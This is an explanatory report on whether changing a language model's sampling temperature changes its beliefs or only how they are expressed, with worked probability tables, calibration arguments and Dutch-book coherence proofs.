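# Whether changing sampling temperature changes what a language model believes

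## What temperature does, and what it would be for it to change a belief

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Temperature is a number that sharpens or flattens those probabilities before the system picks a piece, and whoever runs the model can usually set it. Lower temperatures generally make the text more predictable, and higher ones make it more varied. It is less clear whether the probabilities are degrees of belief. If they are, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the model more confident in what it believes. If the model's beliefs lie elsewhere, temperature only affects how it expresses them.

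### How a model writes

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network takes in the text so far, called the context, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, positive numbers that add up to 1. The system then draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the network again on the longer text. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the question "Who directed Fight Club?" as an example. The first draw may give "David", which the system adds to the question, and the next draw may give "Fincher".

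Randomness enters only when a token is sampled. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses that the network itself is deterministic, so the same context and weights (the numbers learned in training) always give the same logits. Aboulalaâ compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line divided into segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. Temperature changes the lengths of the segments before the throw.

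The resizing consists of dividing every logit by the temperature T:

`p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)`

Here z_i is the logit of token i, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the division does nothing. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show that the same distribution can be computed without logits, by raising each probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T and then renormalising (dividing by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1). The two forms agree because a token's logit differs from the logarithm of its probability at T = 1 only by a constant that all tokens share, which cancels in the fraction. Setting T to 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before renormalising, and setting T to 2 takes their square roots.

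Suppose the context is "The cat sat on the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "mat", "chair" and "train", with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so "mat" gets probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.665. Dividing by T changes the logits to 4, 2 and 0 at T = 0.5, and to 1, 0.5 and 0 at T = 2. The last column gives the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, which is zero when one token has all the probability.

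| Temperature | mat | chair | train | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T → 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.64 |
| T = 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.20 |
| T = 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.47 |
| T → ∞ | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.58 |

The power form gives the same rows. Squaring 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 yields 0.442, 0.060 and 0.008; these total 0.510, and 0.442/0.510 is 0.867.

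### What a single step preserves

At any finite temperature above 0, tokens keep their order of probability, because dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order. "Mat" is 2.7 times as probable as "chair" at T = 1, 7.4 times at T = 0.5 and 1.6 times at T = 2. In general, the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals the gap between their logits divided by T, and temperature changes nothing else in a single step. The order of propositions can still change, because several tokens can express the same proposition.

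Entropy rises with T. Mattei and Loureiro prove this by relating entropy's rate of change to the variance of the logits under the current probabilities. In terms of T, the rate is Var(z)/T³, which is never negative and is zero only when all the logits are equal. The proof covers only one sampling step, and the entropy of whole answers can behave differently. Among all distributions with a given entropy, the tempered one is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

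Anyone who knows T and the resulting probabilities can also undo the change exactly. For example, squaring the T = 2 row of the table and renormalising gives the T = 1 row. Temperature doesn't change the logits, because the division happens after the network has computed them. At T = 0.1, though, "train" has a probability of about two in a billion, so someone who could only count sampled words would have no practical way to recover its original probability of 0.090.

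At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so systems instead pick the token with the largest logit, which is called greedy decoding. A network with logits 2, 1 and 0 and another with logits 20, 1 and 0 then both output "mat" every time. The first is in some sense far less committed to "mat" than the second, but the output no longer reflects the size of the gaps between logits.

### A credence about the next token and a credence about the world

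A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain thinks rain is more likely than not, but would not be very surprised by a dry day.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a hundred predictions a 70% probability each, about seventy will come true. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which they compute by grouping answers of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

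A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. During training, the less probability the model gave to the token that came next, the larger its penalty, and the average penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. So training pushes the model towards calibration, at least about tokens.

Post-training is the training that follows pretraining, on instructions, human preferences or rewards. Aboulalaâ argues that it concentrates probability on preferred responses without a matching gain in accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro report that base models start out fairly well calibrated and that reinforcement learning makes their calibration worse.

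Whether a probability is calibrated depends on which event it is for, and Aboulalaâ separates the event "this token comes next" from the event "this assertion is true". If most people who write "The Great Wall of China is visible from" go on to write "space", a network that gives "space" a probability of 0.9 is predicting the text well, but 0.9 is not the probability that the wall is visible from space. Aboulalaâ calls a next-token probability "an estimated token frequency, not a degree of belief in a proposition". *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) makes the same distinction for scientific inference, where the network supplies probabilities of token sequences but the scientist wants probabilities of states of the world.

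Inferring what a model believes from its token probabilities requires a bridge principle, a rule that turns those probabilities into a credence in a proposition. The simplest one Keeling and Street consider sets the model's credence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* equal to the probability of the token "Yes" when the model is asked whether he did. They reject it, partly because "sure" and "absolutely" affirm the proposition just as well. Changing the temperature changes the next-token probabilities, but whether it also changes the model's credences about the world depends on the bridge principle.

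### Two views of the dial

On the belief-change view, next-token probabilities are the model's credences, or at least fix them, so changing the temperature changes the credences. One argument for this view is that a credence should show up in what its holder says and does. What the system writes depends on the tempered probabilities, and the untempered ones have no effect of their own. Another argument is that logits have no scale until somebody chooses a temperature. A network trained throughout at T = 2 could reach exactly the same probabilities as one trained at T = 1 by having logits twice as large. A logit gap of 1 therefore corresponds to no particular degree of confidence by itself, and it is hard to see how the logits alone could determine a degree of belief.

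On the expression view, the model's beliefs are in place before temperature is applied, and temperature changes only how they are expressed. Keeling and Street give the main argument for this view: the user sets the temperature from outside the model, whereas a model's credences, if it has any, presumably belong to the model and reside in its weights. How temperature works at a single step also supports the view. It acts after the last layer, no part of the network reads the adjusted probabilities, and anyone can reverse the adjustment. Only the sampled token goes back into the network.

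People who run models tend to hear the same thing. The University of New Mexico's teaching page *The temperature parameter* (2026) states, "Temperature doesn't change what the model knows." Together AI, a company that hosts models for others, tells its customers that sampling controls "do not change the model itself". As claims about the weights, both are plainly right, and someone who thinks temperature changes a model's beliefs can accept them. The disagreement is over whether the weights alone determine what the model believes.

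The expression view can answer the question of scale. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is not arbitrary. Training repeatedly corrected the probabilities at that setting, so they have a claim to express the model's beliefs that the probabilities at 0.5 lack. That seems a good reply for a base model's estimates of the next token. It is weaker after post-training, which may have sharpened the probabilities while T stayed at 1, and it doesn't explain how probabilities of tokens relate to credences in propositions. Keeling and Street claim only that T = 1 removes a distortion, and they know of no mechanism that would guarantee that the spread of a model's answers reflects its credences even then.

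The argument from the user's choice also assumes that the user can choose the temperature. Aboulalaâ reports that the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all default to T = 1, while DeepSeek uses 0.6 in its web interface. Aboulalaâ also reports that several frontier models now reject any setting but the default, because their developers tune the sampling together with post-training. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, tells its users that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature they send. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) still allow for requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 that set their own temperature. Where the developer fixes the temperature and trains the model around it, temperature looks less like outside interference and more like part of the system. This weakens the argument from who chooses but not the argument from position, because temperature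 still acts at the same point in the computation.

If changing the temperature changes a model's beliefs, a researcher who measures the model's uncertainty at T = 0.7 is measuring something that exists only at that setting. If temperature changes only how the model expresses its beliefs, the same measurement is a distorted reading of an uncertainty that doesn't depend on temperature. Likewise, lowering the temperature makes the model more confident on the first view, but only makes it sound more confident on the second.

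### Three accounts of what a belief is

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "belief", which philosophers explain in more than one way. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts theories based on internal representations with theories based on behaviour.

On the internal account, a belief is a state inside the system that causes its behaviour. This is close to what Keeling and Street call mentalism, the view that credences are real states that, together with the agent's preferences, explain its behaviour. They think researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean this, but they find the evidence that such states exist inconclusive. Researchers have trained small separate networks, called probes, to distinguish true statements from false ones better than chance using a model's internal activity. This suggests that the activity carries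 information about truth, but it does not show that the model has a degree of confidence in each proposition. If it has such states, and they are computed before the softmax, changing the temperature does not change them.

Dispositionalists identify a belief with a pattern of tendencies to act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that thing, along with one's other beliefs, were true. Temperature changes what a system tends to write, so this account gives more support to the view that temperature changes beliefs. How much support it gives depends on whether the relevant tendencies are those of the network alone or of the network together with its sampler, and on whether writing "mat" more often is the kind of act Stalnaker had in mind.

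The remaining account, interpretationism, assigns whatever credence makes best sense of an agent's choices. The statistician Leonard Savage gave a formal precursor when he proved that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility under one unique set of credences. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the idea by giving models 500 cases each in kidney disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. For each case they collected sixteen outputs, including a stated probability, yes-or-no decisions and bets at set odds, and asked whether a single number, read as the model's credence, could predict some of the outputs from the others. For highly capable models it could, ranking outcomes correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. The predictions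 were much less accurate for weaker models.

Their fitted rule for a yes-or-no decision lets us calculate roughly what temperature would do on this account. In log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of "yes" over that of "no"), the rule is a + b × logit(c), where c is the credence, logit(c) is its log-odds, and a and b are constants for that kind of decision. If the model decides in a single token, sampling at temperature T divides the whole expression by T. The model is still equally likely to answer yes or no at the credence where the expression equals zero, but at a lower temperature its choices follow that threshold more strictly. Such a change in its choices would give an interpreter no reason to revise c.

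The stated probabilities might change with temperature, and Smolin and Wilder use them to set the scale on which they read the credence. A lower temperature would favour whichever number the model was already most likely to write, so if a model usually writes 70% and occasionally 40%, lowering the temperature raises its average report. Whether the inferred credence would also change is unknown, since Smolin and Wilder took every response at temperature 1.

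## A yes-or-no question read at three temperatures

The disagreement is easiest to see in a question with two possible answers, such as Keeling and Street's "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network at T = 1 gives "Yes" a probability of 0.80 and "No" a probability of 0.20. Squaring both probabilities and renormalising gives their values at T = 0.5, and taking square roots and renormalising gives their values at T = 2.

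| Temperature | Yes | No | Odds of Yes to No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 16 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 to 1 |

Someone whose credence is 0.94 should accept a bet that risks £10 to win £1 on Fincher, but someone whose credence is 0.80 should refuse it. So if the probability of "Yes" is the model's credence, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 turns a bet the model should refuse into one it should accept, without any new information about the film. A defender of the expression view will think that absurd and conclude that at most one row gives the credence. A defender of the belief-change view could reply that a network with a different sampler setting is a different believer, so no believer has changed its mind without a reason.

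### Which number a researcher gets

One way to find the 0.80 is to ask the question many times at T = 1 and count the "Yes" answers. This works only at T = 1. At T = 0.5, for example, about 94 answers in 100 will be "Yes". The other way is to request the log-probability of "Yes", which is the logarithm of its probability. Whether that number changes with the temperature depends on the software.

vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, normally reports the same log-probabilities at every temperature. A user asked on the project's forum, in *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text, how to calculate*, for the log-probability of one fixed answer at two temperatures. The reply, which cites the project's user guide, explains that vLLM computes log-probabilities from the network's raw output before it applies temperature. An answer in another thread, *How to get probs directly*,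 adds that vLLM also computes them before it applies cut-offs such as top-p, which discard unlikely tokens. A code change submitted to vLLM makes an optional mode return the values after temperature and the cut-offs, because researchers doing reinforcement learning may need them. Such training often requires the probability that the model would write the text it produced, which depends on the probabilities after temperature is applied.

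OpenAI's interface also seems to return log-probabilities calculated before temperature is applied. OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* presents them as a way to assess a model's confidence in a result, and its example code sets the temperature to 0 by default. If the interface applied temperature first, every chosen token would have a probability of 1 at that setting, and the values would give no information about confidence. *Playing with Temperature and Top-p in Open AI's API* states that changing the temperature doesn't alter the returned values, and explains how to convert them to probabilities at temperature T by dividing each log-probability by T, exponentiating, and renormalising.

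Two researchers studying the same model at T = 0.5 can therefore report 0.94 and 0.80 without either making a mistake. Keeling and Street warn that temperature threatens every common technique for measuring credences, including reading output probabilities. With interfaces like these, the warning applies much more to counting answers than to reading log-probabilities. Whether the software records log-probabilities before or after applying temperature is an engineering decision and doesn't tell us which number is the credence. Outside users can't run the comparison on models that accept only the default temperature.

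### From "Yes" to a credence

This report has so far treated the probability of "Yes" as the credence. Keeling and Street reject this simple bridge principle because other words also affirm. They also reject an additive principle, which sums the probabilities of all the tokens that mean yes, because a network gives some probability to tokens such as "triangle" and "Basingstoke" that neither affirm nor deny. The probabilities of the yes-words and the no-words therefore sum to less than 1.

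That shortfall may be small at T = 1, but a high temperature enlarges it. Suppose "Yes" has probability 0.72, "No" has 0.18, and a hundred stray tokens share the remaining 0.10 equally. At T = 2, the stray tokens together have 0.71, while "Yes" falls to 0.19 and "No" to 0.10. Under the additive principle, the model would then have a credence of 0.19 in a proposition it is still twice as likely to affirm as to deny.

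Their normalised principle avoids this by dividing the total for the yes-words by the total for the yes-words and no-words together, so the stray tokens drop out and the readings return to 0.94, 0.80 and 0.67. Keeling and Street object that some of the words it drops, such as "probably", "perhaps", "unlikely" and "unsure", do express an attitude to the proposition, so their meaning doesn't make them irrelevant as it does "triangle". Counting such words raises a different problem, because the word and its probability are two separate scales. If "Yes" has 70% and "probably" has 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them into one credence.

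Lowering the temperature can move those two scales in opposite directions. Suppose "Probably" has probability 0.5 at T = 1, "Yes" 0.3 and "No" 0.2. At T = 0.1 the system writes "Probably" about 99 times in 100. The normalised principle uses only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so it gives a credence of 0.98 even though the system almost always hedges.

Keeling and Street's last objection is that a model may give different probabilities for "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", though the questions mean the same thing. Changing the temperature doesn't remove the difference. If the two wordings give 0.80 and 0.70 at T = 1, they give 0.94 and 0.84 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.60 at T = 2. The probabilities converge only in the limits, to 1 as T approaches 0 and to 0.5 as T approaches infinity.

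All of these rules assume that the token "Yes" affirms something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a speaker's intentions settle what her words mean. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada and may be about a car in Britain, and the speaker's intentions determine which kind of English she is speaking. They hold that language models lack such intentions, so their outputs have no literal meaning, although people can still learn things from them. If that is right, a probability of 0.80 for "Yes" isn't a degree of assent at any temperature. A weaker kind of rule might survive, on which "Yes" is a symptom of some internal state, as a rash is a symptom of measles. That rule would need evidence that "Yes" goes with the state, and could not rely on what the word means.

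### A definition that leaves the temperature open

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend nearly the same rule that Keeling and Street reject. They put every question in the form "Is it the case that p?", where p is a proposition. They add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more", and do the same for all the ways of dissenting. Then

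`credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)`

For practical purposes they suggest counting only "Yes" and "No", which on the Fincher numbers gives 0.80.

Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged and emphatic answers. They think a rational speaker says "I am certain" only when her credence is high, and nobody could check whether a model meets that standard if such phrases were already used to calculate its credence. This is a better reason for excluding "probably" than the one that excludes "triangle". It doesn't help much with a model that answers "Perhaps" nearly every time, because the definition would then derive its credence from whatever small probabilities "Yes" and "No" have left. They also limit the definition to what they call revealed belief, since it would give wrong results for a model that could lie.

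Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether the result counts as a credence depends on how the model was trained. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant. A base model's internal states exist to predict text, so even if some of them represent the world, a false representation that helps with prediction is not defective. They conclude that base models generally have no beliefs. Later training can change this if human raters reward truthful answers, because truth may then become part of what the model's internal states are for, and those states can be beliefs. They acknowledge that raters may reward only what the raters themselves think is true. They also argue that the credences of a model trained this way should obey the laws of probability, which is better tested with several related questions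 than with one.

The definition doesn't mention temperature, so 0.94, 0.80 and 0.67 all literally satisfy it, each at its own temperature. Hofweber and colleagues describe the probabilities they use as internal to the model, which suggests they mean the untempered ones, but they give no argument for that choice. Someone who thinks temperature changes belief could accept the definition and apply it to the probabilities the system samples from.

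Hofweber and colleagues, however, also write that a stronger belief is harder to give up in the light of new evidence. Suppose a user adds a paragraph to the prompt claiming that somebody else directed the film, and this reduces the gap between the logits of "Yes" and "No" by 1.5. At T = 1 the gap was 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, so it is now −0.11 and "No" is slightly ahead. Dividing the gap by any positive temperature leaves it negative, so the paragraph changes the answer to "No" at every temperature. By this measure, the belief was no stronger at T = 0.5, where "Yes" had a probability of 0.94, than at T = 2, where it had a probability of 0.67. This argument assumes that the added paragraph counts as evidence for a language model, and Hofweber and colleagues doubt that anything yet does. It also assumes that only one word means yes.

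### When several words mean yes

Temperature can change which answer is more likely when several words express the same answer, but never when each answer has only one word. Suppose that at T = 1 the network gives "Yes" 0.25, "Sure" 0.20, "Yeah" 0.15 and "No" 0.40. The three affirmative words add up to 0.60, so on Hofweber and colleagues' definition the model mildly believes that Fincher directed the film. At T = 0.5, the squares of the affirmative probabilities are 0.0625, 0.04 and 0.0225, which total 0.125, and the square for "No" is 0.16, so the credence is 0.125/0.285, or 0.44. The credence drops below 0.5 when T falls below about 0.62, and it approaches 0 as T approaches 0 because "No" is the most likely single word.

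Merging the synonyms before applying the temperature gives a different result. The model then has two answers, yes with probability 0.60 and no with probability 0.40, and lowering the temperature makes yes more likely.

| Temperature | Credence in yes, tempering each word and then adding | Credence in yes, adding the words and then tempering |
|---|---|---|
| T → 0 | 0 | 1 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
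| T = 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| T = 2 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| T → ∞ | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Deployed systems apply temperature to each word separately. This is awkward for the view that temperature changes belief, because the model's credence would then depend on how many informal ways English has of saying yes. In the high-temperature limit, the four words become equally likely, and three of them mean yes, so the model's credence would be 0.75 for every proposition with these same four possible answers, whether or not it is true.

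The expression view fits this case better, but only without the common idea that low temperature makes a model state more firmly what it already thinks. Here the model's probabilities favour yes by 0.60 to 0.40, yet at low temperature it writes "No" every time. On the expression view, the sampler has changed which answer the model gives, not what it thinks, so low-temperature output can misrepresent the direction of a belief as well as its strength.

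The columns' agreement at T = 1 isn't an independent reason to prefer that temperature. If we start from the tempered probabilities at T = 0.5 and merge the synonyms there, the two methods agree at T = 0.5 instead. A reason to prefer T = 1 has to come from how the network was trained.

### Why the training temperature might be special

As Keeling and Street point out, the objection that the user sets the temperature from outside the model also applies to other sampling settings. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. If "Yes" had a probability of 0.80 and the threshold were 0.75, only "Yes" would remain, and the model would appear certain.

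The objection shows that the settings can't all give the right reading, but one of them still might. Keeling and Street suggest the training temperature, with top-p set to 1 so that it discards no tokens.

A short proof supports them. For each token in the training text, the network pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token. This penalty is the log loss, and its average is the cross-entropy. Suppose "Yes" follows the question in a fraction q of cases and the network gives it probability r. The average loss is

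`L(r) = -q ln r - (1 - q) ln(1 - r)`

and its slope is (r − q) / (r(1 − r)). The slope is negative when r is below q and positive when r is above it, so the loss is smallest when r equals q. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster who wants the best score can do no better than report the true probability. If q is 0.80, the average loss is 0.500 for a network that reports 0.80, 0.544 for one that reports 0.67 and 0.615 for one that reports 0.94. Training at T = 1 therefore pushes the probability at T = 1 towards 0.80. Training at T = 2 would push the probability at T = 2 there instead, so what the proof favours is the training temperature, whatever that happens to be.

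Real networks fall short of the best possible network that the proof identifies, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a reason to expect some calibration from them too. They treat a base model as a probability distribution over whole strings of text. They multiply every probability above a certain threshold by a factor s, then renormalise. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s has magnitude δ, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the strings above the threshold and the share of real text that those strings make up. If δ is not zero, some other value of s would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. A network flexible enough to imitate the rescaling should therefore end training with a small δ.

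Kalai and colleagues multiply probabilities, whereas temperature raises them to a power, but the same reasoning applies. A network can reproduce the effect of a temperature setting by scaling the weights that produce its logits. If some temperature other than 1 gave a lower loss on the training text, further training could achieve the same reduction by adjusting those weights. Once no such reduction is possible, T = 1 is the best single temperature for text of that kind.

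That result is weaker than it may sound. Kalai and colleagues point out that δ measures calibration at only one threshold and is a weaker requirement than expected calibration error. Even a model that gives every string the same probability has a δ of zero. Similarly, the best single temperature for all text could still be wrong for questions about films, if overconfidence there cancelled underconfidence elsewhere.

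### Frequencies of text, best guesses and facts

In the proof, q is how often "Yes" comes next in the training text, not the probability that Fincher directed the film. The two can differ even for a perfect base model, because people write false things, such as that the Great Wall is visible from space. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) cites a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow banana.

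Training with log loss produces useful probabilities when the training text is mostly true. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Multiple-choice questions are a favourable case because answer keys are usually correct.

Later training, which Wagner and Abend examine stage by stage, further weakens the argument for T = 1. Training on example responses still uses the log loss, but the target is now how often each answer appears in the responses developers chose to include. Reward-based training scores individual outputs rather than the distribution over them. The score is highest when all the probability goes to the best-rewarded response, although developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model. The score does not push the probability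 of "Yes" towards 0.80 in particular. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with 80% confidence that "Yes" is right scores best on average by writing "Yes" every time.

On Hofweber and colleagues' account of belief, base models generally have no beliefs to measure, even though the log-loss argument for T = 1 works best for them. The models that may have beliefs on this account are those that developers have trained on rewards, including rewards for truthfulness, and the argument works worst for these. A defender of T = 1 can avoid this difficulty by holding that base models do have credences, but then needs a different account of belief.

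Wagner and Abend think that token probabilities shouldn't be read as event probabilities. They distinguish three uses for a set of probabilities: matching how often things appear in text, choosing the best response, and estimating how likely an event is. Their example is a coin that lands heads more often than tails. A model that continues ordinary text about the coin may write "heads" even more often than the coin lands heads, because of habits in the writing. A model that has to guess the next toss should say "heads" every time, so the model's probability of saying "heads" doesn't match the coin's probability of landing heads in either case.

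The same distinction applies to Fincher. Suppose a model has a well-calibrated credence of 0.80 in "Yes". If it also writes "Yes" 80% of the time at T = 1, it will be right 68% of the time on average. At T = 0.5 it will be right 76% of the time, and as T approaches 0 this rises to 80%. Lowering the temperature improves the score while the credence stays at 0.80. On this picture, a low temperature turns a forecast into a best guess. This changes what the model does with its belief, which favours the expression view.

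Even for a perfect base model, the probability at T = 1 may not match the credences of the people who wrote the training text. Suppose everyone who answers the question there has a credence of 0.80 that Fincher directed the film, and writes the answer they think more likely. They all write "Yes", so training with log loss pushes the network's probability of "Yes" to 1. Wagner and Abend say that the network's probability matches the chance of an event only if the people or systems producing the answers have correct beliefs and give each answer with a frequency equal to their credence in it. People who want to answer correctly have no reason to meet the second condition.

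Wagner and Abend conclude that many reports of overconfident language models rest on "a category error", because the probability of writing an answer was never supposed to equal the probability that it is correct. That seems too strong as a claim about credences. They are mainly concerned with whether the numbers match the world, but a believer's credences can be badly wrong and still be its credences. A token probability can also carry information about a credence without equalling it. Suppose each answer is a single word, and "Yes" has probability 0.90 for one question and 0.60 for another at T = 1. The first "Yes" will remain more probable than the second at every finite temperature, so a reader could still learn which proposition the model favours more strongly.

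They recommend asking the model to state a probability to get the size of the number right. Training for accuracy doesn't push a model to exaggerate when it is asked how likely something is, because 0.80 can then be the correct answer. They concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but cite a comparison in which stated probabilities did better than token probabilities. The system still samples the stated figure token by token at the set temperature.

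## A three-way race, and whether the numbers still add up

We can't tell from one question about Fincher whether a model's credences are rational, because that depends on how its credences in different propositions fit together. Suppose A, B and C are standing for office and exactly one will win. We ask a system three separate questions, "Will A win?", "Will B win?" and "Will C win?". At T = 1 it answers "Yes" with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively, and "No" otherwise.

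These numbers are coherent if read as credences, meaning they obey the laws of probability. One such law is that the probabilities of exclusive outcomes covering every possibility add up to 1. But temperature acts on each question separately. For B at T = 0.5, squaring 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.09 and 0.49, so "Yes" gets 0.09/0.58, or 0.155. A stays at 0.5 throughout because its "Yes" and "No" are equally likely.

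| Temperature | A wins | B wins | C wins | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T → 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.155 | 0.059 | 0.71 |
| T = 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |
| T = 2 | 0.50 | 0.396 | 0.333 | 1.23 |
| T → ∞ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

At T = 0.5 the candidates' probabilities leave a 29% chance that nobody wins, although one candidate must win. The error can be much larger with more candidates. With ten equally likely candidates, the probabilities would sum to 0.12 at T = 0.5 and to 2.5 at T = 2.

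### A bet that loses whoever wins

Someone whose credence in B winning is 0.155 should be willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays £100 if B wins for about £15.50. At T = 0.5, a bettor with the credences in the table would sell a bookmaker a ticket on each candidate for £50, £15.52 and £5.88, or £71.40 in total. One of the candidates wins, so the bettor pays out £100 and loses £28.60. At T = 2, the bettor would buy all three tickets from the bookmaker for £122.90, collect £100 and lose £22.90.

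Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor is open to one exactly when no probability distribution fits the bettor's credences. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use this theorem to measure incoherence as the largest profit an opponent could guarantee per £1 of total stake. This profit equals the smallest distance from the credences to a coherent set, where distance means the largest change to any one credence. In the race, the opponent does best by staking equally on all three candidates, which guarantees a profit of a third of the gap between the sum of the credences and 1. That is 0.095 at T = 0.5 and 0.076 at T = 2.

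### Why checking negations isn't enough

Researchers often test coherence by asking about a statement and its negation and checking that the two probabilities add up to 1. Temperature can't cause a failure on this test. Suppose that at T = 1 a model answers "Yes" to "Will B win?" with probability 0.3 and to "Will B not win?" with probability 0.7. The two questions then have the same probabilities with "Yes" and "No" swapped, and temperature changes both in the same way, so the two "Yes" probabilities always add up to 1. At T = 0.5, for example, they are 0.155 and 0.845. A researcher who tested only negations would find consistent pairs for all three candidates and miss the Dutch book.

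The probabilities become inconsistent when the questions involve more than two outcomes. "Will B or C win?" should get "Yes" with probability 0.5 at T = 1, and therefore at every temperature. But at T = 0.5, the separate credences for B and C add up to only 0.21.

### One question that lists every candidate

The system could instead answer "Who will win: A, B or C?" with a single token. The softmax makes those three probabilities add up to 1 at every temperature. At T = 0.5 they are 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. But the yes-or-no question still gives A a probability of 0.50, so a bookmaker could pay the yes-or-no price of £50 for a ticket that returns £100 if A wins, then sell it back at the three-way price of £65.80.

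Someone who thinks temperature changes belief could say that only the list shows the model's credences. This removes the Dutch book, but it makes the credences depend on how the list divides the possibilities. If the options are "A" and "somebody else", A has a probability of 0.5 at every temperature. Naming B and C separately raises A to 0.658 at T = 0.5, though nothing about the election has changed. The result for synonyms of "yes" likewise depended on whether the words were merged before or after applying the temperature.

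### Coherent at one temperature at most

When three or more options have nonzero probability, yes-or-no readings can be coherent at one temperature at most. The proof for a single race is original to this report.

Suppose the options' probabilities of "Yes" add up to 1 at some temperature, and none is above 0.5. At least two must then be below 0.5, because two at exactly 0.5 would leave nothing for the others. Lowering the temperature reduces every probability below 0.5 and leaves one at 0.5 unchanged, so the sum falls below 1. Raising the temperature takes the sum above 1.

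Now suppose that one option, the favourite, has a probability above 0.5. The sum is 1 only when the rivals' "Yes" probabilities together equal the favourite's "No" probability. Let g be the amount by which the favourite's logit for "Yes" exceeds its logit for "No", and let h be the amount by which a rival's "No" exceeds its "Yes". Dividing that rival's "Yes" probability by the favourite's "No" probability gives

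`r(T) = (1 + exp(g/T)) / (1 + exp(h/T))`

and the sum is 1 only when these ratios, one for each rival, add up to 1. They do at T = 1. Since there are at least two rivals, each ratio must then be below 1, which means that every h is larger than g. Lowering T therefore increases the denominator by a larger factor than the numerator, so every ratio falls, and raising T makes every ratio rise. They can add up to 1 only once. A race at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for instance, sums to 0.86 at T = 0.5 and to 1.20 at T = 2. With a single rival, h equals g and the ratio is 1 at every temperature, which is why negations always pass.

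Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, had already proved a more general result about human forecasters. It covers any rule that adjusts each probability using only its original value. Suppose someone thinks that exactly one of ten events will happen and that all ten are equally likely. The rule must give all ten the same new probability, and to be coherent these must add up to 1, so 0.1 stays at 0.1. The probability that one of a given three will happen must then stay at 0.3. The same reasoning with finer divisions covers every fraction, so the only rule that keeps coherent probabilities coherent is one that changes nothing.

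Their theorem covers every such rule, not just temperature, but it needs a large supply of equally likely events, while the proof for the race needs only three options. Temperature on a yes-or-no question is a rule of their kind, since at T = 0.5 it turns 0.3 into 0.155 whatever the question is about. On a list of options, what A's 0.5 becomes depends on how the other half is divided, so a whole distribution can be recalibrated at once without incoherence. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) does this for human forecasters with one adjustable number, where earlier work had concentrated on binary forecasts.

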